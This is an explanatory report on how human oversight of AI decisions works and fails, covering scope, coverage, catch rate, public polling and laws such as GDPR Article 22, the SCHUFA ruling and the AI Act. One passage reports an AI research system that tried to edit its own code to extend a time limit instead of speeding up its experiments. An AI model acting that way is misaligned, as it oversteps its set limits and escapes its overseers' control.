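# Human oversight of AI decisions in practice, and how to measure the gap between principle and use

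## What human oversight of an AI decision means, and the four steps where it can fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system produces and can stop it or change the result. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to score risks, rank applicants and read scans, and more recently to carry out whole tasks on a computer. These systems make mistakes, and human review is one of the safeguards that lawmakers and AI companies propose most often. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. A human-oversight requirement is any law, policy or public promise that a person will review, supervise or be able to overrule an AI system's decisions.

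*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, usually while the system runs, to reduce the risks sufficiently. An organisation can let people monitor a system without giving them the power to intervene, or give them that power without letting them see what is going on.

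### What counts as a decision

Suppose a model estimates that a claimant probably has undeclared income. Software turns the estimate into advice to refuse the claim, an official records the refusal, and a payment system stops the money. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat prediction, recommendation, decision and execution as separate steps, and a person may be involved at any of them. But the earlier steps can determine the later ones if the official nearly always follows the advice. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use "decision" for anything a system produces, including scores, recommendations and outputs that trigger actions. They also cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

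Software agents broaden the meaning of "decision" further. An agent combines a language model with tools. The user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and the tools carry out the plan in files, websites and databases. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user gives the agent discretion as well as work, because the agent also chooses the procedure. Their example is a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. That was also a decision, and someone who read only the final results would not have known about it.

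### In the loop, on the loop, after the event

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate and the watcher to a switch, and their test is to imagine the person absent. If decisions stop when a caseworker goes home, she was in the loop, but if they continue, she was at most on the loop.

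Arrangements that look almost alike can fall on opposite sides of that line. On an influential scale of automation from 2000, the computer at one level acts only if the human approves its suggestion, while at the next level it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If nobody responds, the computer acts only at the second of these levels. One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lane, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. A person can only set limits on the braking beforehand, such as how sensitive its trigger is.

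Review after the event happens once the decision has taken effect. Someone audits last week's log, or re-examines a case because the person affected has complained. An audit mostly improves future decisions, while a successful complaint can undo an old one, though the complainant has already lived with it for a while. If an office holds its decisions until a Friday review and releases them afterwards, Baum and Laux count the review as before the event, even if days have passed since the decisions were made.

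Usage is not settled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model. The phrase therefore covers both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the phrase does more harm than good. They note that a typical definition requires human input "at some level" but doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can step in, or whether stepping in has any effect.

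Baum and Laux go further and argue that approval by itself is not oversight. On their account, an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it, whereas a person who must click "approve" is part of the process. Their usage is narrower than the common one, since much legal writing treats a person's presence in the chain as oversight. They are right that a routine click protects nobody, whichever usage one prefers. A mandatory sign-off does still guarantee that no decision takes effect when nobody is there to approve it, which someone who only watches the process cannot guarantee.

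### Four steps from the rule to the corrected decision

An oversight requirement can change an outcome only if four conditions hold. First, the rule has to apply to the decision (scope). Second, a person has to see the case before the decision takes effect. Coverage is the share of in-scope decisions that a person sees in time. Third, the person has to recognise the error. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs under review that reviewers recognise as wrong. Fourth, the person needs the authority and the means to correct the error.

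An imaginary benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year. An AI system reads each claim with its documents, calculates the claimant's income and proposes to pay in full, pay less, refuse, or hold the claim for a fraud check. The office promises on its website that a human is in the loop. One claimant is a cleaner whose employer reported the same month's wages twice. The system calculates her income as twice the true amount and proposes to cut her award.

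The office's written rule requires a caseworker to approve every refusal. It doesn't cover cuts, so the system can apply one and send the letter overnight without anyone breaking the rule. The rule doesn't cover fraud holds either, although a claimant who waits two months for her money may see little difference between a hold and a refusal. This is a failure of scope, which rule-writers can cause by naming the final ruling and forgetting the outputs that drive it. The AI Act's oversight duties, for instance, exclude systems only "intended to perform a preparatory task", and Langer and colleagues list the meaning of that exception as an open question.

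Now suppose the office's rule covers cuts but promises only that staff will "review" them. There are too many to read before the weekly payment run, so staff either read a sample that leaves out the cleaner's claim or read every file the following Monday, after the run. Coverage has failed in both cases. Sampling can still be reasonable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a tool could set aside the obviously sound cases so that reviewers have fewer to study. But the tool has to identify those cases correctly, and a duplicated wage entry may look ordinary.

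Suppose next that her claim reaches a caseworker in time. His screen shows one income figure and a proposed award, and the two identical wage entries are in a document three clicks away. The figure looks plausible, so he approves it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, divides this step into three parts: the relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes a case where all three happen. A credit-scoring system rejects an adult because someone typed the wrong age, and a person spots the mistake from the applicant's photograph. The photograph is evidence that does not depend on the faulty entry, whereas the only income evidence on the caseworker's screen is the system's own total.

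Finally, suppose he opens the document and finds the duplicate. He cannot edit the income figure because it comes from another agency's database. He can refer the case to a supervisor with a backlog, or override the award and file a written justification, but the payment run starts at four. He adds a note to the file, and the reduced award goes out. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button or a channel for input that the workplace ignores by default. They also suspect that having to file a report after each override will discourage some reviewers from overriding. Gaube and colleagues separate the reviewer's own capability, which includes permission, skill and willingness, from whether any useful intervention is feasible at that moment. The caseworker is short of both, because he lacks permission to correct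 the figure and has little time to use his other options before the payment run.

The website's statement was accurate each time, since a human approves the refusals, reads a sample, approved this cut and found the mistake, but the cleaner always got the same letter. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, considers it a myth that human supervision makes a decision non-automated. Wilson and colleagues point out that some legal protections apply only to solely automated decisions, those in which no person takes a meaningful part, which gives organisations an incentive to mention a human and do nothing more.

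The success rates of the four steps multiply, because a wrong decision must fall within scope to reach a reviewer, arrive in time for someone to notice the error, and be noticed before anyone can correct it. Even excellent caseworkers can't correct a claim that the rule never sends them. Coverage of all claims can also differ from coverage of the wrong ones, so an office whose staff read only the easier half of the files may intercept very few errors. The four steps also don't account for false overrides, in which a reviewer changes or rejects a correct output. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people did this because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much.

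### What the review is for

The chain treats oversight as a way to fix wrong decisions, but people also want other things from it. *Humans in the Loop*, a law article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists several roles for the human. In corrective roles, the person catches errors, adjusts a decision to an unusual situation, or counters bias. The person may also stand by to take over in a malfunction, give reasons that make the outcome more acceptable to those it affects, protect their dignity by sparing them treatment as mere objects, or be legally and morally responsible for the result.

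A review can easily serve one of these purposes and not another. If a caseworker phoned the cleaner, heard her out and explained the cut, but could not change the figure, the cleaner would have spoken to a person but would still be short of money. A second program that compared wage records would fix her award but give her nobody to talk to. A reviewer who takes one file at a time can also miss unfairness, because each decision can seem defensible even when the system cuts awards more often for one group than for another. Gaube and colleagues assign the job of finding such patterns to people who study aggregate data over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

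Human review is also meant to make someone responsible for a decision, but it can appear to serve that purpose while doing the opposite. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight policies move the blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff, who have little say over how the system works or why the agency bought it. Passi and Singh use the established phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who is there to absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. In the benefits example, the office could hold the caseworker responsible for the cleaner's award even though the caseworker could not edit the figure.

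### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions, which the Dagstuhl report adopts. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system and the case to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. People lack it when they have not slept, or when their job is too dull for a normal person to stay focused on. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds the example of an overseer under threat from someone else. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist university admissions overseer who may have ample knowledge and power but overrules the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

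A reviewer can also have the wrong intentions without malice. A hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and check the system for unfairness has two jobs that may conflict. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues mention, create a similar conflict for an honest reviewer.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome exactly when he has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has the right intentions. If they are right, an office that gives its reviewer no usable information or no working override, and then blames him for the outcome, is blaming someone who was not morally responsible for it.

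The theory doesn't specify how much access or power is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. EDPS (2026) likewise calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and allows lighter arrangements where it is low. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. This standard is harder to meet, since a well-informed, well-meaning reviewer with a working override can still miss things. It also covers what happens before the review begins. For example, the caseworker could meet all four conditions, and the cleaner would still lose her money if the rule covered only refusals.

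## What the public says it wants

Few Americans want AI to make important decisions about people by itself. In July 2026, a Rutgers-led team surveyed 5,154 US adults, recruited online by a market research company, about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on any of these without human supervision. More people accept AI that assists but leaves the final call to someone else (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). But 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, want no AI involved. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, *Large majority opposes using AI to make final call on hiring*, likewise found more mixed views about AI that only reviews applications than about AI that makes the final hiring decision.

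A human-oversight requirement wouldn't satisfy people who want no AI. If the benefits office has a caseworker approve each refusal, a model still reads their claims. Some of them would presumably prefer a caseworker's review to none, but counting them as supporters of oversight would exaggerate its popularity.

Many people think AI does these jobs badly. In YouGov's (2026) spring survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, 57% rated AI worse than professionals at judging court cases and 50% rated it worse at choosing job candidates. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 22.3% of Americans thought generative AI systems make the right decisions without human supervision. If quality were the only objection, opposition should fade as the systems improve. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people has fallen since 2023,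 by seven points for driving and five for medical advice.

In two surveys, most people wanted humans to keep a role in certain decisions even if AI were more accurate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, which asked what they would prefer to rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. A combination of AI and a human was chosen by 81%, a human alone by 14%, and AI alone by 3%. The Collective Intelligence Project asked a similar question in the ninth round of its international survey, Global Dialogues, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. In that round, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans, and 65.8% said the same about deciding the rules everyone lives under.

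Respondents may not have believed the premise that the machine was proven and accurate. Some may have pictured a chatbot that had recently given them a wrong answer. But at least 45% of every demographic group in the ninth Dialogue also agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That reason doesn't depend on error rates, so a better catch rate wouldn't fully address it.

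People also want to be able to reach a human. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults about a legal right to interact with a real person. About 73% wanted this right in government, 74% in education and essential services, 76% in legal proceedings, and 79% in medical and mental health care. Support was also 79% for cases where an AI "decides against you". The article paraphrases the poll question and describes the results sometimes as support for an "option" and sometimes as support for a legal right, which are different demands. Neither guarantees that the human they reach can correct the decision.

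### How absolute the principle is

The most firmly worded poll finding concerns weapons. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), commissioned by a technology policy think tank, polled 1,976 US adults online on 25 February. It found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. The poll took place during a public dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, though 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

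"Always" applies to only one kind of decision there. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), from the consulting firm EY, reports responses to a more general statement in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. Seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential. But someone can think oversight is essential and still let a shop's software apply a discount unsupervised. None of these surveys included a question about whether AI should *never* decide anything without human oversight, so none shows majority support for a rule that broad.

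YouGov came closer by asking about specific tasks. In June 2026 it asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. 65% definitely would not let it fly a passenger plane, and 55% definitely would not let it decide whether they got a job. Opposition was weaker for errands. The most popular tasks on the list were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling the respondent's calls and messages, but only 28% definitely or probably would let AI do each of these.

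Answers differ widely between users and non-users. Among people who use AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate that purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never use it. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable may use it more, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. Answers about particular tasks also seem to reflect a general attitude toward AI. In CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use in military analysis.

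Most people want control over software agents too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on its sixth Global Dialogue, a survey of about 1,000 people from around 70 countries. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if this made them slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when AI makes an error. These preferences require different arrangements, since asking permission involves the user before every action, while stepping in after an error only requires that somebody notices the error and can be reached.

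The sixth Dialogue also found that 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Participants trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, while elected representatives and civil servants were among the least trusted. This is awkward for the benefits office, where a civil servant would oversee the AI's decisions.

People who distrust officials may think AI would do better and still not want either to decide for them. In the ninth Dialogue, 36.6% again rated AI above their representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and 8.4% wanted another human to. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves. The participants were mostly young (67% were under 35), urban and digitally engaged, and the Collective Intelligence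 Project cautions that its survey is not a nationally representative poll.

### What people do as consumers

In the EY survey, 16% of respondents had, in the previous six months, used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. About one in ten used agents to buy products, and 11% let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. The share who had used autonomous AI was 24% in what EY calls pioneer markets, where people use AI more and have more training in it, and 11% in the markets it calls lagging.

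EY also asked what people would prefer in particular situations:

| Situation | AI acts by itself | AI as an assistant | Would not use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming loyalty offers or discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Resolving customer service or billing issues | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Home security | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Navigating a motor vehicle | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| Sending a digital avatar to online meetings | 19% | 30% | 51% |
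| Making financial investments | 14% | 53% | 33% |

The money at stake explains part of the pattern, since far more people would let AI handle a discount than an investment. But it doesn't explain why half of the respondents wouldn't use an AI avatar in meetings at all, since few meetings matter as much as a pension. Perhaps they expect to attend in person. Convenience also has limits as a motive, since 57% hoped for faster service from organisations that use AI but only 25% hoped to have fewer decisions to make.

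It is tempting to set the 16% against the seven in ten and conclude that people say one thing and do another. The figures don't establish that. They add up to less than 100%, so in principle nobody need belong to both groups. Someone can also consistently let an agent buy groceries and object when a parole board uses AI. The shopper chose the agent and can stop using it, whereas the prisoner chose nothing and has much more to lose. The unattended banking is harder to explain away, because mistakes there can be expensive. (The 16% is also a share of people and not of decisions, so it can't be compared directly with how often firms automate.)

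A better sign of a gap between attitude and habit comes from Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Morning Consult polled 1,501 US adults in late May, and more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Each of them was the human in the loop for their own decision. Some of the answers were surely too trivial to be worth checking, but about as many people had used AI for medical information that week.

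Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that people's opinions don't translate directly into how they act. They also found that the vast majority of AI survey questions measure what people know or believe, so there is much less evidence about what they do.

### What the wording does to the answer

Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, found that 85% were concerned about losing human oversight. The question was "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?", and the item was "Loss of human oversight in AI use". People could answer that they were extremely, very or somewhat concerned, not at all concerned, or unfamiliar with the topic. The 85% includes the 27% who chose "somewhat", which was the only option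 for people with a mild worry. The other 58% were extremely or very concerned.

A year later, the same company put a more personal statement to 1,690 US adults. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 48% agreed that they worried about losing control over decisions that affect their lives because of AI, and 52% disagreed. But 85% of the same respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down. The answer options may explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because the topics also differ. The personal statement had two ways to agree and two to disagree, while the shutdown item had two degrees of concern and only one way to be unconcerned.

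One problem with agree/disagree questions is that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, shows how easily this can happen. The programme showed 1,202 US adults arguments for and against regulating AI that makes life-impacting decisions. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing, but 59% to 69% also found the arguments against it convincing, so at least a third must have found arguments on both sides convincing. That's sensible, but a pollster who had shown only the arguments against regulation could have reported a majority for them.

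Verasight's respondents may also have understood "oversight" in different ways. One may have pictured a caseworker approving every refusal, and another an engineer with an off switch. The question does not specify which decisions a person would review, whether the review would come in time, or whether the reviewer could change anything. A company whose staff audit one decision in a hundred and a campaigner who wants to ban that policy could therefore both cite the 85% as support.

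The answer options also affect the results. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision on a loan without supervision, but 25% of YouGov's respondents in the same summer would definitely or probably let it decide on their mortgage or loan without oversight. Part of the difference may come from the samples. But Rutgers respondents with a moderately favourable view could choose AI that only assists, and YouGov's 25% includes people who were only "probably" willing.

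Most of these questions don't mention any downside to oversight. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When the wording mentioned slower AI development, 80% still wanted the government to maintain rules. The two statements differ in other ways, but responses to the second are probably closer to what people would accept in practice.

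Human oversight attracts slightly more support as a general principle than it does for small conveniences, but less than it does for grave decisions. Seven in ten of EY's respondents call oversight essential, while 63% would rather have an assistant or no AI when they redeem a discount. For grave decisions, fewer than one in ten respondents in the Rutgers survey support AI that decides alone. Answers to questions about human oversight in general seem to average over tasks about which people feel very differently.

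### Questions that make people choose

A trade-off question makes clear what people would have to give up. Quinnipiac's question about scans partly does this, because anyone who insists on a human alone gives up accuracy. But respondents could also choose "both" without accepting a longer wait, a higher bill, or the risk that a doctor overrides a correct reading. The sixth Global Dialogue did include a drawback to permission, but "slower" could mean two seconds or two days. A more precise question would offer a choice between an AI reading today and a reading checked by a radiologist in two weeks, at the same price.

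Pollsters can also test their wording by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Verasight did this in June 2026 with a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor and 69% when it mentioned only "a Senator", a difference about as large as chance could produce in groups of that size. Pollsters could use the same method to measure how much support for "human oversight" depends on whether the question describes approval of every case or a weekly audit.

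Conjoint experiments vary several features at once. Researchers could show people pairs of imaginary benefits offices that differ at random in their error rate, waiting time and use of human review, and ask which they would prefer to handle their claim. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate the effect of each. Suppose people choose an office 62% of the time when a caseworker reviews its decisions and 38% when nobody does, a difference of 24 points, and each extra week of waiting lowers an office's chance of being chosen by 6 points. If every week counts equally, respondents value the review about as much as a wait that is four weeks shorter. The experiment never asks them whether they approve of oversight, so a habit of agreeing with survey questions doesn't inflate the result.

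Respondents to the Maryland survey, run by the Program for Public Consultation, read a briefing and arguments from both sides before giving their opinions. Of these respondents, 79% favoured government tests of decision-making AI before anyone uses it, and 78% favoured audits of programs already in use. A treaty to ban the development of weapons that fire without human control had 74% support, down from 81% in 2024. Most respondents therefore supported regulation even after reading the arguments against it, though the sample was online and opt-in. The questions covered tests and audits of whole systems, so the results don't show whether people would prefer these to having a person approve each decision.

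Deliberative polls let participants discuss the issues with each other. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy and development, describes one on AI agents from November 2025. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, also from Stanford CDDRL, describes an earlier forum that discussed agents in October 2024, in partnership with Meta. Companies with an interest in agents, including Meta and PayPal, also took part in the 2025 project, which makes the balance of the briefing materials especially important. Participants end up better informed than the general public, so their conclusions are a guide to what people might want after thinking about oversight. A legislator who wants to know how voters would react tomorrow still needs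 an ordinary poll.

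## What the rules require, and which decisions their wording leaves out

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the result. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, requires a human to make a federal agency's final decision when its impact is likely to be high. Only seven documents require the human's part to be "meaningful", which is meant to rule out an official who approves everything.

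Nine of the twenty documents are national versions of a single EU privacy law, and several others borrow its wording, so fewer than twenty legislatures worked this out independently.

The seven stricter documents roughly agree that in a meaningful review, the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's advice. But none of them sets a standard that an inspector could apply to a particular review. In the imaginary benefits office, the caseworker who cut the cleaner's award had the authority to override the system and looked at one screen before he approved its proposal. An inspector couldn't tell from the documents whether his review was meaningful.

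Green mainly objects that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms. Legislators appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that a reviewer protects either, and the documents that do cite research mostly use it to warn about over-reliance. Green concludes from the research that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, and he proposes that agencies justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it. Even someone more optimistic about reviewers should worry about his narrower point that restricting solely automated decisions changes nothing in criminal courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already.

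The main laws place their duties on different people and start from different dates. This is how they stood in early October 2026:

| Rule | Who must do what | For which decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Organisations need a legal exception to make the decision, and must then provide safeguards such as human intervention on request | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | In application since May 2018 |
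| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Providers design systems that people can oversee; deployers assign competent people to oversee them | Outputs of high-risk AI systems | In force since August 2024, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Organisations inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention | Significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
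| California's 2026 law on firing | Employers may not leave the decision to AI alone | Decisions to fire a worker | Adopted in September 2026 |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Employers obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | Hiring and promotion decisions where a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion | Enforced since July 2023 |

### When a score is already the decision

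Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result, so Article 22 secures a review after the decision for people who ask for one.

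Suppose the benefits office has a clerk click "approve" on every cut its system proposes. Read literally, Article 22 no longer applies, because the decision isn't solely automated. The cleaner would then lose her right under that article to ask for human intervention.

Data protection authorities reject this reading. Their joint EU guidance requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture". But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is still unclear exactly how much involvement the article requires. They also think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. The record of the clerk's click looks the same whether or not she read the file.

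An organisation can also keep the human's role unchanged and say that the machine's output is not a decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what information it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

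The Court held that calculating the score can itself be the decision. Article 22 has three conditions, and the Court found that all three were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The scoring was automated profiling, and no human involvement at SCHUFA kept it from being "solely" automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

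The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal but couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. (The German court had noticed a similar problem with its own country's legislation, which regulates how companies *use* a score but not how they create one.)

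SCHUFA therefore makes relabelling harder. Involving a loan officer doesn't take the score outside Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling doesn't define a threshold for "strongly", so a bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers is presumably covered, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60 is. The case also involved two separate companies, whereas the benefits office runs its own system and could look up how the system calculated the cleaner's income. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly, arguing that a decision can count as automated even if the responsible person has real power to decide otherwise, provided that the automated result was decisive. On that reading, having a caseworker who nearly always follows the system would not be enough to avoid Article 22.

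### Firing by signature

California's new law bars employers from leaving a firing to AI alone. Suppose a warehouse's software lists forty workers for dismissal because of low output, and a manager signs all forty letters in an hour, an average of ninety seconds each. Under any ban on AI-only decisions, the workers' protection depends on whether a court thinks the manager took part in the decision or merely delivered it.

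An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, also dealt with cases between these two. It would have banned employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they relied "primarily" on one, a human reviewer would have had to look at other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. This requirement tests a review better than a signature does, because the reviewer has to consult something that didn't come from the system. But employers would have had to judge when they were relying "primarily" on the software, and would have had a reason to say they weren't.

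### "Meaningful" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the stricter wording, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The rule would now cover a decision that a clerk approves with a click, without reading it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in any detail, but it lets ministers specify in regulations what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore widen or narrow the rules' scope without passing another Act.

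Parliament also loosened the restrictions on decisions that the rule covers. The UK had inherited the GDPR's ban on these decisions, with its three exceptions. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where they use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. They must inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The benefits office would therefore have less reason to pretend that a caseworker was involved, since it could admit that nobody was and still make the decision. The cleaner would have clearer rights than if a clerk's click had taken her case outside the rule, but she would be using them after her benefits had been cut.

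### "High-risk" systems and "effective" oversight

The AI Act takes a product safety approach. Its scope depends mainly on what a system is for, and much less on whether a person signs off its outputs. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that oversight's stated purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

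Neither article generally requires a human in the loop. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, the Act doesn't set a share of outputs a person must see, so an office could have someone watch a dashboard and argue that this is enough.

At present, nobody has to comply with either article. The duties were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

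The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A system for a listed use can avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory task or checks a completed human assessment. The provider makes this judgement before the system goes on sale, and no authority reviews it in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this a notable gap. A tool that its provider describes only as support may in practice determine the result, because people tend to accept its suggestions. The article that requires providers to address that tendency doesn't apply, because the tool isn't classified as high-risk.

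The Act limits this exception by always treating a system for a listed use as high-risk if it profiles people. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify as preparatory, but software that predicts which applicants will perform well would not, even if its provider calls the prediction a recommendation. The provider of the benefits system would also find the exception hard to claim, because estimating a claimant's economic situation is close to a standard example of profiling. But the provider is still the first to decide whether its own product profiles people.

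For systems that remain in scope, Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will just put a warning in the manual. They argue that because the Act requires *effective* oversight, a measure that doesn't work shouldn't satisfy it. They also point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which contribute to it. A deployer could therefore buy a well-designed system and give one trained, properly authorised employee far more cases than she can read.

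It would be hard to prove that her oversight was ineffective. One bad approval doesn't establish automation bias, so an expert would need a series of decisions, perhaps with timestamps to show how quickly she made them. Even then, people may disagree about which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. Corrêa and colleagues add that the Act has no provisions on how long oversight should last.

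A company could comply with both articles and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier draw this conclusion from the SCHUFA ruling, because the system's output may determine the result even when the overseer is trained and aware of automation bias. They also doubt that SCHUFA's scoring system is an AI system as the AI Act defines one. If they are right, the AI Act would not require human oversight of the score that led to the most important ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR.

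### New York City's hiring law

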